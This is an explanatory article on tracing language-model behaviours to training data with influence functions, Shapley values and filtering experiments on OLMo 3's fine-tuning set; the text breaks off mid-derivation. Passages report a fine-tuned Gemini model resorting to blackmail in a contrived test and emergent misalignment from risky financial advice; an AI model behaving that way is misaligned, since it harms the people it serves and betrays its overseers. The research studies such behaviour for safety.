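# Tracing fine-tuned behaviour back to pretraining documents with influence functions

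## What influence functions measure and what credit within the fine-tuning set leaves out

Training data attribution aims to identify which texts in a language model's training data account for a given behaviour. One of its main tools is the influence function, which was developed in robust statistics in the 1970s and applied to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how a model's output would change if a single training text counted for slightly more or less. Language models learn in stages, from different data each time. This complicates attribution, because a score computed over one stage's data takes as given whatever the model learned in earlier stages.

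### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) over an enormous body of text. Few developers publish that text, but Ai2, a non-profit research institute, does so for its OLMo models, which therefore often appear in work on attribution. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes one such project, in which two researchers asked where a model's ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and moral choices comes from. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a model saw a given text in training, lists the contents of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus: web pages that a quality classifier ranked in the top tenth, academic papers, mathematical web pages and proofs, code from GitHub repositories with at least two stars, Wikipedia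 and Wikibooks.

Many recent models then go through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of text. According to Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, OLMo 3's mid-training covers about 100 billion tokens, concentrated on mathematics, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text, including a conversation with a helpful assistant, but doesn't reliably stay in the assistant role.

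Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The resulting assistant may have dispositions, which are tendencies that show up across many prompts, such as refusing some requests or agreeing with the user too readily. Because dispositions mostly become visible after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning set is the obvious place to look for their cause. It is also small enough to compute an influence score for every example. Whether these scores can identify the cause depends on what they measure.

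### From leave-one-out to the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed attribution as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change without this training point? The literal way to find out is to delete the text, train again and compare the two models. The name for this is leave-one-out. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write it as

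$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $D$ is the whole training set, $i$ is the text in question and $V(S)$ is the score of a model trained on the subset $S$. Their $V$ is predictive performance, but any measurable behaviour will do, such as the share of prompts on which the model refuses.

Leave-one-out needs a new training run for every text, which rules it out for a corpus of millions of documents. It is also noisy, because two runs on identical data with different random seeds give somewhat different models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the reasons to question leave-one-out even as an ideal. The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without retraining.

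The derivation takes three steps, here in the form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on text $z$, a number that falls as the model predicts $z$ better. Training on $N$ texts finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $\bar L(\theta)$, the average loss over those texts. Now give one text, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the optimum move:

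$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)\,\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and it stays zero as $\epsilon$ changes and the minimum moves along with it. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*),$$

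where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. This is the shift in the parameters. The last step carries it to the query, the prompt and answer whose origin is in question. If $f(\theta)$ is some measurement on the query, such as the log-probability of the answer, the chain rule gives

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

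Multiplying by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding one more copy of the text. Multiplying by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting it.

As an illustration, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, the texts are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from $\theta$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the text 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, so its influence on $\theta$ is $+4$ and the estimated effect of deleting it is $-4/3$. The true effect is $-2$, since the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor because 9 is a third of the data. With a thousand numbers and the same mean, the estimated effect of deleting a 9 would be $-4/1000$, and the true effect would be $-4/999$.

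In the formula, the training gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$ describes how the text pushes on the parameters, and it is close to zero for a text that the model already predicts well. Koh and Liang make this point for logistic regression, where examples with high loss have more influence and outliers can dominate the fit. The query gradient $\nabla f$ describes which parameter changes would alter the answer, and in which direction.

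A plain dot product of these two gradients would measure whether the text and the query push the model's parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the other training texts, whose effect Koh and Liang describe as "resistance". If many texts constrain a combination of parameters, adding or removing one barely changes it, but if few do, a single text can change it a lot. Koh and Liang showed the difference with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given test 7, but including it reveals that some of those images hurt.

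The inverse Hessian also takes the most computation. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it, often with a layer-by-layer method called EK-FAC. They multiply the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then take the dot product of the result with each training text's gradient.

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. This is usually false for neural networks, because developers stop training early and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may therefore have no usable inverse. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. Grosse and colleagues interpret the damped score as the effect of reweighting a text under a penalty for moving away from the trained model, which is a somewhat more local effect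 than that of training without the text. Koh and Liang checked their scores against real deletions, but on a logistic regression that classified images of the ten digits, for which the assumptions hold. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, deleted each in turn and retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

Sign conventions differ between papers, so comparing their scores requires care. If $f$ is the query's loss, the formula gives a helpful text a negative score, because extra weight on it lowers the loss. If $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, the same text scores positive. Sindlinger and colleagues use the loss but drop the minus sign because they score the effect of leaving a text out, so helpful texts score positive. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence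 Functions* (2020), a positive score likewise means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

### Marginal credit

When the formula is applied to fine-tuning, the $N$ texts are the fine-tuning examples, the Hessian is that of the fine-tuning loss, and $\theta^*$ is the final model. The formula has no term for pretraining text, which affects the result only through the base model. Every counterfactual the formula can express, such as deleting or doubling a fine-tuning example, starts from that same base model. The score therefore measures marginal credit, which is the change in behaviour from adding or removing fine-tuning data while everything else, including the base model, stays the same.

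Marginal credit is a perfectly good quantity. The trouble starts when someone reads it as a share of the explanation. Suppose, as an illustration, that an assistant shows some behaviour on 90% of test prompts, and that one could afford to train it in all four combinations of data:

| Data used | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 0 |
| Pretraining only | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0 |
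| Both | 0.9 |

"Fine-tuning only" means training an untrained network on the small set alone, from which it would learn too little to answer coherently. Removing the fine-tuning set lowers the measured behaviour by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and removing pretraining lowers it by $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$. These drops add up to 1.7, nearly twice the original 0.9. An auditor who looked at only one of the two datasets could therefore attribute almost all of the behaviour to it, or all of it in the case of pretraining, without making an arithmetic error.

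The double counting arises because the two sources multiply rather than add. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formal version of this idea, in which fine-tuning reweights the answers that the base model already gives:

$$q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left[-E(x,y)/\beta\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q$ is the probability after fine-tuning. $E$ is low for the answers that fine-tuning favours, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. An answer with probability zero under the base model still has probability zero after fine-tuning, however large the factor.

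In the toy example, the odds of the behaviour are 1 to 9 in the base model and 9 to 1 in the final one, so fine-tuning multiplied them by 81. If the base model's rate were 0.01, the same factor would give a final rate of 0.45, and the fine-tuning set would get a marginal credit of 0.44. If the base rate were 0.5, the final rate would be 0.99 and the credit 0.49. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds by the same amount in all three cases, but its credit ranges from 0.44 to 0.8 depending on the base rate. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition, which makes the value of a change in the data conditional on the model's current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget.

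A constant factor is a simplification that suits fine-tuning with a numerical reward and a penalty for straying from the base model. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on written answers, Li and Liu define the factor as whatever would turn the base model's answers into the demonstrated ones. A model that imitated the demonstrations perfectly would then behave the same whichever base model it started from, as long as that base model could produce them. But a model could only imitate them perfectly on prompts like those in the fine-tuning set, and people tend to care about how it would behave on prompts that nobody thought to include. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests, as one hypothesis for why some traits resist removal, that the model falls back on what pretraining made likely where the fine-tuning data leave behaviour underspecified.

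### Shares that add up

There is a standard way to get shares that sum to the total. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, treats the data sources as players who join one at a time. It records what each adds on joining and averages over every possible order. With two sources there are two orders. If pretraining joins first it adds 0.1, and fine-tuning then adds 0.8. If fine-tuning joins first it adds nothing, and pretraining then adds 0.9. The averages are $(0.1+0.9)/2 = 0.5$ for pretraining and $(0.8+0)/2 = 0.4$ for fine-tuning, which sum to 0.9. For $n$ players the formula is

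$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Ghorbani and Zou applied this rule to training data. A player in their scheme can be a single example or a whole source, and one of their experiments valued 22 British health centres by the patient records each supplied. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies four axioms, including efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the total.

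In the toy example, 0.1 of the behaviour appears with pretraining alone, none appears with fine-tuning alone, and the remaining 0.8 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits that 0.8 evenly between the two datasets because its axioms require it, not because of anything observed in the model. It also averages over both orders of training, so half the weight goes to fine-tuning before pretraining, which no developer would do. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) puts the worst-case computation for $n$ data points at the order of $2^n$ trained models. The Shapley value is mostly useful here as a warning that the same four runs support crediting the fine-tuning set with either 0.8 or 0.4.

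### Redundancy

Even the 0.8 can fall to zero when each example is scored separately. *Absolute Shapley Value* gives the simplest case, a dataset that contains two identical examples. Deleting either one from the training data of a support vector machine (a classic type of classifier) changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns both a score of zero, even when deleting both would make the model fail.

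Fine-tuning sets can be redundant in a looser way. Suppose the toy set has 10,000 examples, and any 1,000 of them are enough to switch the behaviour on. Deleting one example leaves the rate at 0.9, as does deleting 9,000, but deleting 9,001 drops it to 0.1. Every example gets a leave-one-out credit of zero, so the credits sum to zero even though the whole set raises the rate by 0.8. Influence functions also give zero credit, because they measure a slope and the curve is flat at the full set. Shapley values within the set (taking the base model as given) do sum to 0.8, but every example gets the same value, 0.00008. These values don't show which examples to remove, and they are small enough to be lost in the noise between training runs.

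Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give their effect as a group. Google DeepMind notes that attribution methods usually simulate removing a little data, which works when a behaviour depends on a few examples but works badly when any large enough subset will produce it. Something like the second case seems to occur in real models. Rosser and Lee found that, for most behaviours they tested in OLMo 3, deleting the top-scored tenth of the fine-tuning examples did no better than deleting a random tenth.

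Uniformly low scores across the fine-tuning set don't show that the behaviour comes from pretraining. Scores would be low if the set had no effect, but also if it contained ten times as many examples as the behaviour needed. Only removing or replacing most of the set can separate these cases. There is an indirect link to pretraining, because a behaviour that the base model can almost produce already should need little fine-tuning, and many different subsets of the set could then be enough to produce it. This is a reason to examine the pretraining data, but it leaves open which documents matter. Redundancy is also a problem in pretraining data, where thousands of pages may have much the same content.

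### Three questions about origin

"Where did this behaviour come from?" can mean at least three things:

1. Given this base model, which fine-tuning examples mattered?
2. Which pretraining documents shaped the base model?
3. Which pretraining documents would change the final model if one removed them and then repeated the fine-tuning?

The ordinary influence function, computed over the fine-tuning set, estimates the effect of the fine-tuning examples. The same formula estimates how pretraining documents shaped the base model if it is computed over the pretraining corpus at the base model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues took this second approach. Some of their queries were answers from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the scores on pretrained models and list combining the two stages as future work. A high score in their setting means that a document made the base model more likely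 to produce the answer's text, an effect that fine-tuning may have since amplified or suppressed.

Pretraining documents can rank very differently depending on whether their effect is measured before or after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of each of two behaviours by 81. In the base model, one batch of pretraining documents raises the probability of the first behaviour from 0.01 to 0.1, and another batch raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.9. Judged on the base model, the second batch looks more than four times as important as the first (0.4 against 0.09). After fine-tuning, the first behaviour has a probability of 0.9 with its documents and 0.45 without them, while the second has a probability of about 0.999 with its documents and 0.988 without them. The first batch now looks roughly forty times as important as the second.

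Part of this depends on the scale of measurement. On the log-odds scale, the factor of 81 becomes a constant that cancels, so each batch has the same effect before and after fine-tuning. Influence studies mostly score a loss, which is a log-probability and behaves more like the log-odds when the answer is rare. Users see the rate, meaning how often the model gives the answer. Two studies could therefore disagree about which documents matter and both be right, if one measured the loss and the other measured the rate.

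Tracing a pretraining document's effect through to the final model comes closest to what most people mean when they ask where a behaviour came from. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) poses this version of the problem. The direct method would be to remove each document in turn, pretrain and fine-tune again, and compare the results, which is impractical for a whole corpus. A formula that estimates the effect instead has to account for where fine-tuning starts. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum and training always found it, the final model would be the same whatever base model it started from, and every pretraining document would deserve a score of exactly zero. In practice, fine-tuning tends to end near its starting point, and Chen and colleagues include that closeness in their formula so that it can capture a pretraining document's effect on the final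 model.

The type of change matters as well as the stage. Matlin and colleagues distinguish deleting a document, reweighting it slightly and replacing a whole mixture of data, and they insist that an estimate for one does not justify a claim about another. An influence score estimates the effect of slight reweighting, but people who want to clean up a corpus are usually considering large-scale deletion or replacement.

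### When the fine-tuning set is the right place to look

Credit within the fine-tuning set can still be appropriate. Suppose the set teaches the name of an invented product that appears nowhere in the pretraining corpus. The base model gives the name at a rate of 0 and the final model at a rate of 0.9, so the set's marginal credit is 0.9. Removing pretraining would also lower the rate by 0.9, because the model could no longer read the question, so pretraining would get half the credit under the Shapley value. Few people would find that helpful, because no particular pretraining document has anything to do with the name. If the name occurs in only twenty fine-tuning examples, those twenty explain why the model gives it.

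Behaviours of more concern for safety can also originate in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base version of its Gemini 3 Flash model several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the answers, so most of the difference in behaviour must come from the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the answers from OLMo's fine-tuning data, both behaviours largely disappeared. Removing the prompts that mention dates had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, but replacing the answers to those prompts with the other model's removed it. Deletion was therefore the wrong test, even though the behaviour came from the fine-tuning set.

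Many behaviours probably come partly from fine-tuning and partly from earlier training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines preference training, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In OLMo 3, this stage raised the model's compliance with harmful role-play requests from 39.3% to 70.0%. Attribution within the preference data can explain the increase of about 31 points, but not the 39.3% compliance rate the model already had before that stage.

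It is hard to tell in advance whether fine-tuning will *elicit* an ability that the base model already has or *teach* one that it lacks. Li and Liu place the boundary where the base model's probability of the answer approaches zero, because the reweighting account no longer holds there. In practice, they ask whether the base model could produce the answer within a reasonable budget, for example once in many samples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can both score zero before fine-tuning. They propose measuring how much the fine-tuning set taught the model by adding up its loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtracting the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the information from the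 set that the model absorbed and can use on new cases. They expect elicitation to need little of this information and teaching to need more. The measure is a total for the whole set, so it cannot rank examples, though it might indicate whether ranking them is worthwhile. Rosser and Lee use deletion experiments to distinguish elicited from taught behaviours in OLMo 3, and refusal is their clearest example of a taught one.

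## Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

If a disposition comes from particular fine-tuning examples, retraining the model without them should remove it. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried this on OLMo 3 in 2026. Fine-tuning was a sensible place to intervene because later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to add little to safety behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests.

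### A cheap stand-in for OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,268,468 examples in Dolci Think, the fine-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each example pairs a prompt with a reasoning trace and an answer. Retraining on all of them for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee discarded examples longer than 8,192 tokens and drew a 1% sample, about 25,000 examples, that kept the full set's mix of categories. They then fine-tuned the mid-trained model on this sample with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The corrections had rank 64, meaning each is the product of two thin matrices that share a dimension of 64.

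This short fine-tune learned the format of a reasoning model well. It separated its reasoning from its answer cleanly in 97.6% of responses, compared with 35.2% for the mid-trained model and 99.6% for Ai2's released model, which was fine-tuned on the full set. It was much less convincing as an assistant. A judge model rated whether each response was a usable answer in the assistant's role. The share of responses scoring above zero was 14.5% for the mid-trained model, 49% for the short fine-tune and 98% for the released model. Any change to the data that makes the model worse at staying in role will therefore seem to reduce every assistant-like behaviour.

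To choose behaviours, Rosser and Lee put large numbers of questions to the released model, partly with a search tool called SURF, and picked seven that it showed more than the mid-trained model did:

- bold text and other structured formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- politically liberal answers
- answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party
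- heavy validation of the user's feelings ("your feelings are valid")
- refusal of potentially harmful requests, with an attempt to redirect the user

Each behaviour had its own 100-question test and rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against the rubric. With 100 answers, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the tests could show a behaviour disappearing but would easily miss a modest reduction.

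### Scoring the examples

Rosser and Lee scored all 25,000 examples for each behaviour with four kinds of attribution method. In the simplest, an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each example from −5 to 5. They prompted the judge to ignore the topic and look for patterns of response or reasoning that could indirectly encourage the behaviour. They refined the prompt on 100 examples, using ratings from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the reference.

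The probe works on activations, the internal numerical states of a model as it processes text. For each behaviour, the larger 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote some answers that displayed it strongly and others that avoided it. A logistic regression then learned the direction $\hat w$ in activation space that best separates the two groups. The score of a training example $x$ is

$$s(x) = \hat w^\top\big(h(x) - \mu\big),$$

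where $h(x)$ is the model's average activation over the example and $\mu$ is the mean of these averages across the training set.

The activation-based method instead compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Its simplest variant uses

$$s_{\text{act}}(x) = \hat v^\top\big(h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the activations of the mid-trained model and the short fine-tune, and $\hat v$ is the direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations on prompts that elicit the behaviour. An example scores high if fine-tuning moved the model's internal state on it the same way.

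Of the four methods, only EK-FAC, the approximation to the influence function, estimates how the behaviour would change if the training data were different. The judge and the probe rank examples by how much they resemble the behaviour, whether or not training on them causes it.

EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, more GPU time than any other method. Most of that time was spent fitting the Hessian approximation, which can be reused for every behaviour. The judge must reread the whole set for each behaviour, and it was the most expensive method overall. Retraining cost more than any of the scoring. Testing seven behaviours with four methods at two removal levels would require 56 training runs, not counting the random controls.

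### What removal did

For each method, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and in a second pass the top 25%, then retrained from the mid-trained model. They compared this with deleting the same number of examples at random. For six of the seven behaviours, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion, and sometimes did worse.

The most striking case is the validation of feelings. Only about 0.2% of the examples, roughly 50, pair "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2%, roughly 300, contain the word "feeling". A 10% cut removes 2,500 examples, enough for a judge with the right rubric to catch nearly all of them. Yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

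Deleting the examples that the probe picked out for ethical frameworks lowered that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the drop came from its failure to become an assistant. Rosser and Lee also used the judge's scores to delete progressively more data for "both sides" framing. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they deleted data at random. A model gradually losing the assistant's role would show the same two declines.

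Refusal was the exception. Deleting the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest did reduce it, and the probe needed much less compute. Dolci Think's composition probably explains part of this. Ettinger and colleagues count about 90,000 examples from safety datasets, or 4% of the total. At that rate the sample would contain around 1,000 safety examples, so a 10% cut could remove all of them.

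Rosser and Lee also took a training set of only coding problems, which had not increased refusal, and added back the quarter of the full sample that the judge or probe ranked highest. This time refusal increased, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. The natural control would be to add back a random quarter, since that would also bring in general conversation and about 250 safety examples.

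### The positive control

These failures would mean little if the attribution methods didn't work at all, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a case with a known cause. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The financial advice causes emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples), but the harmless conversations alone do not. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete and retrained the model on the rest. GPT-4o judged the retrained models' answers to eight questions, with 100 answers per question.

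| Removal method | Finance examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Share of finance examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
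| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did poorly. The 1.8-point gap between it and random deletion could be sampling error in 800 answers. It removed more of the finance examples than the activation-based method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. EK-FAC may have missed finance examples that matter much more than the others. But each method was run only once, so the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

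A filter can fail because the estimator ranked the wrong examples at the top, or because the remaining examples were redundant with the deleted ones. In the control, deleting the right 6,000 examples, identified by their source labels, eliminates the misalignment, so EK-FAC falls short there because its estimates are wrong. The same table also shows redundancy, since about three quarters of the misalignment remained after random deletion removed half of the finance examples.

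The seven behaviours in OLMo 3 have no source labels, so EK-FAC's failure on them is weak evidence about where they come from. We can't tell from EK-FAC's results alone whether the cause is spread across the data or the ranking is bad. The failure of the judge and the probe is stronger evidence because both did well in the control.

Still, the control was easier than the main experiment. A careful reader can recognise bad financial advice, and the deletion budget exactly matched the size of the harmful half. In the main experiment, the budget was 10% or 25% of a varied dataset, and the examples causing a liberal lean might not have looked political. The judge's near-perfect score on the control shows that it can find text that resembles harmful behaviour, but not that it can find text that causes a behaviour without resembling it.

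### Behaviours without their apparent source

Several further tests did not use the attribution scores. In one, Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, which contain little that looks like emotional support or political opinion. In another, they tried to make the mid-trained model act as an assistant without fine-tuning. They started its reasoning trace with "Okay, ", the way its own traces usually begin, and separately they looked only at answers that a judge accepted as usable and in role.

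| Behaviour | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did it appear after training on a narrow domain? | Mid-trained model with the assistant role supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both sides", ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly answers | No | Yes | Closer to the short fine-tune, in some cases fully level with it |
| Bold formatting | No | Yes, but less strongly | Closer, but a gap remained |
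| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but less strongly | Closer, but a gap remained |
| Refusal | Yes | No | No increase with "Okay, "; a gap remained |

Much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning therefore came from the model staying in role more reliably. However, the evidence from filtered answers is limited. Depending on the behaviour, only about 4 to 30 of the mid-trained model's 100 answers passed the judge, and the questions on which it stayed in role may not be typical.

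Rosser and Lee also took responses in which the released fine-tuned model displayed a behaviour, cut them off just before it appeared, and had both the fine-tuned and mid-trained models continue them. The mid-trained model also produced most of the behaviours. Validating feelings and refusal were again the exceptions, and Rosser and Lee conclude that fine-tuning taught the model those two. The test makes it easier for the mid-trained model to show a behaviour, because the fine-tuned model wrote the start of the response and may already have been leading up to it.

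Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, but very few examples do so openly, and deleting 2,500 well-chosen examples had no effect on the behaviour. Filtering therefore doesn't seem to work on everything that fine-tuning teaches. Perhaps the model generalised from a gentle tone in many other conversations. This explanation matches one of Google DeepMind's seven hypotheses for why filters fail, which is that examples with a very mild version of a trait escape detection but are enough to produce the obvious version.

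### The dispute over bold text

Bold formatting is the easiest behaviour to edit out of a dataset, because a pair of asterisks marks it. Rosser and Lee stripped these asterisks from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall.

If that result holds, it's the project's best evidence that the model's use of bold began before fine-tuning. Redundancy among the fine-tuning examples can't explain it, because removing every bold mark leaves no examples of bold to learn from. The edited examples should even have taught the model to write without bold.

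The original result may not hold. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help reported in the comments that removing bold from the right examples does reduce the model's use of it. The reader believed that the original run had edited only the coding examples, although Rosser and Lee describe the edit as covering the training data. The models also started from different levels of bold use. In the original experiment, bold rose from 29% of answers before fine-tuning to 96% after, but in the replication the mid-trained model already used it in 69% of answers once the prompt followed the chat format.

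These two discrepancies support opposite conclusions. A base rate of 69% would mean the base model supplied most of the behaviour, which supports Rosser and Lee's reading, but a successful edit would mean the fine-tuning examples still controlled it. The reader cautioned that the test questions were probably different and asked Rosser and Lee to release their code. Until someone runs both versions on the same questions, the bold result is weak evidence.

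### A spread-out signal or a ready-made assistant

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failed filters. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through a faint signal spread over nearly all the examples, so no removable subset is responsible. Or the mid-trained model may already contain an assistant persona, a set of habits that go together, and almost any assistant-style data will bring out the whole set. They lean towards the persona explanation but say it needs further investigation. They acknowledge that training on coding problems alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because every coding answer might carry a trace of the signal.

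OLMo 3's mid-training data make the persona explanation plausible. Of roughly 100 billion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues list about 8 billion of reasoning traces and 6 billion of instruction data, which they included to prepare the model for fine-tuning. The instruction data include 1.1 billion tokens from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project that also supplied many of Dolci Think's prompts. O'Brien, who works on pretraining for safety at Geodesic Research, raised this overlap in response to the experiment. He added that Nathan Lambert, who formerly led OLMo's post-training, had told him that the distinction between mid-training and traditional fine-tuning is becoming less clear. On this view, Rosser and Lee were deleting examples from fine-tuning data that overlapped with what the model had already learned from in mid-training.

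The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because filtering the fine-tuning data could remove refusal. Dolci Think also takes its safety prompts from Tülu 3, so the mid-trained model had probably seen some refusals, but only fine-tuning on safety examples made it refuse.

Rosser and Lee tested the overlap directly by starting from the model as it was before mid-training. This earlier model gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6% of the time, and the "Okay, " opening didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model had received, it acted as a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering now worked somewhat better, especially when 10% of the data was removed to target validating feelings, and training on a narrow domain reproduced the assistant's habits less fully. Mid-training apparently makes the fine-tuning data more redundant, though the longer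 fine-tuning makes the comparison less clean. Filtering still had less effect than Rosser and Lee had expected, so either ordinary pretraining text already supports much of the persona or the signal in the fine-tuning answers is strong enough by itself.

Google DeepMind found that blackmail in Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern as its confusion about dates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the 540 role-play prompts, out of 10,000 in total, were enough on their own to produce blackmail in the test scenario. Replacing only those answers with OLMo's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's answers to as few as 89 prompts that drew refusals raised the blackmail rate when all the other answers were OLMo's. A behaviour that persists after filtering therefore did not necessarily come from the base model.

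The same swap would be a better test for OLMo 3 than more deletion. A liberal lean that persisted whichever model wrote the answers would support the persona explanation, while one that varied with the model would support the spread-out signal. China-friendly answers would be a good place to start. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of Dolci Think's reasoning traces. Ai2 filtered out traces that excessively reflected Chinese political values, but the released model still gave China-friendly answers. A faint signal may have passed through the filter, but the behaviour could just as easily have originated earlier, in mid-training, which included 1.9 billion tokens of QwQ's reasoning.

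The two explanations are also compatible. One commenter suggested that the fine-tuning data select a persona from the base model through features scattered across the text that a reader can't interpret. That would explain why the judge failed and why unrelated data so easily produce the behaviours. Rosser or Lee replied that, at least in a related case of hidden transfer, they were more inclined to suspect that each document contains subtle meaning that a real expert on the subject could find. Neither view has been decisively tested yet.

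Another objection in the comments was that the title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, is too broad, since the experiment covers only fine-tuning data. Filtering can work well in pretraining, at least for knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from the pretraining data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model made training about 7,000 times less compute-efficient on the unwanted subject, and that the effect grew with scale. Dispositions may be harder to remove this way. O'Brien reports that when his team removed almost all discussion of AI from a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus, the model's alignment improved modestly on a simple test. Adding synthetic text that portrayed AI positively helped far more.

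## Influence functions on pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters

Rosser and Lee's results suggest that much of an assistant's character is in place before fine-tuning starts. If so, its sources lie in the earlier training text, and the next step is to compute influence scores for that text. Grosse and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, were the first to do this for large language models, in 2023. They analysed four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. Anthropic calls the approach top-down because researchers start from something the model does and look for its cause, instead of starting from individual neurons and circuits.

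Influence functions had not been used on models of this size because multiplying by the inverse Hessian and computing a gradient for every training passage took too much computation.

### A matrix small enough to invert

EK-FAC deals with the inverse Hessian through a chain of simplifications. It begins by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_{\hat y}\, J\right],$$

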